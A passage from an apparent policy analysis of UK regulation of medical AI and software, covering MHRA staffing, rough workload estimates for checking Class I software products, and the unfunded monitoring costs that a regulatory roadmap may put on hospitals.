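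A more sceptical view is that new rules help only if the regulator can keep up with the products. The trade association ABHI made a similar argument before the Commission reported, saying that the UK needed the right framework but that the MHRA also had to build up its leadership, staff numbers and skills. A faster regulator would benefit ABHI's members, but it would also benefit patients, because an understaffed MHRA could delay good products and miss bad ones.

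How much this matters depends on what the MHRA chooses to do. If there were 2,000 Class I software products and checking a manufacturer's declaration took two days, checking a random 5% each year would take 200 working days, or roughly one full-time assessor. Checking all of them each year would take about 20 assessors. Regular performance reports could require far more work, because someone would have to read them and follow up the worrying ones. The number of products is also likely to grow.

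The only new money mentioned in the October announcement was for the Airlock. The MHRA can charge manufacturers fees for some of its work, but hospitals cannot easily recover the cost of checking updates, training staff and matching AI results to later diagnoses. If the roadmap gives them those jobs without a budget, they will have to take the money from other care or skip some of the monitoring.
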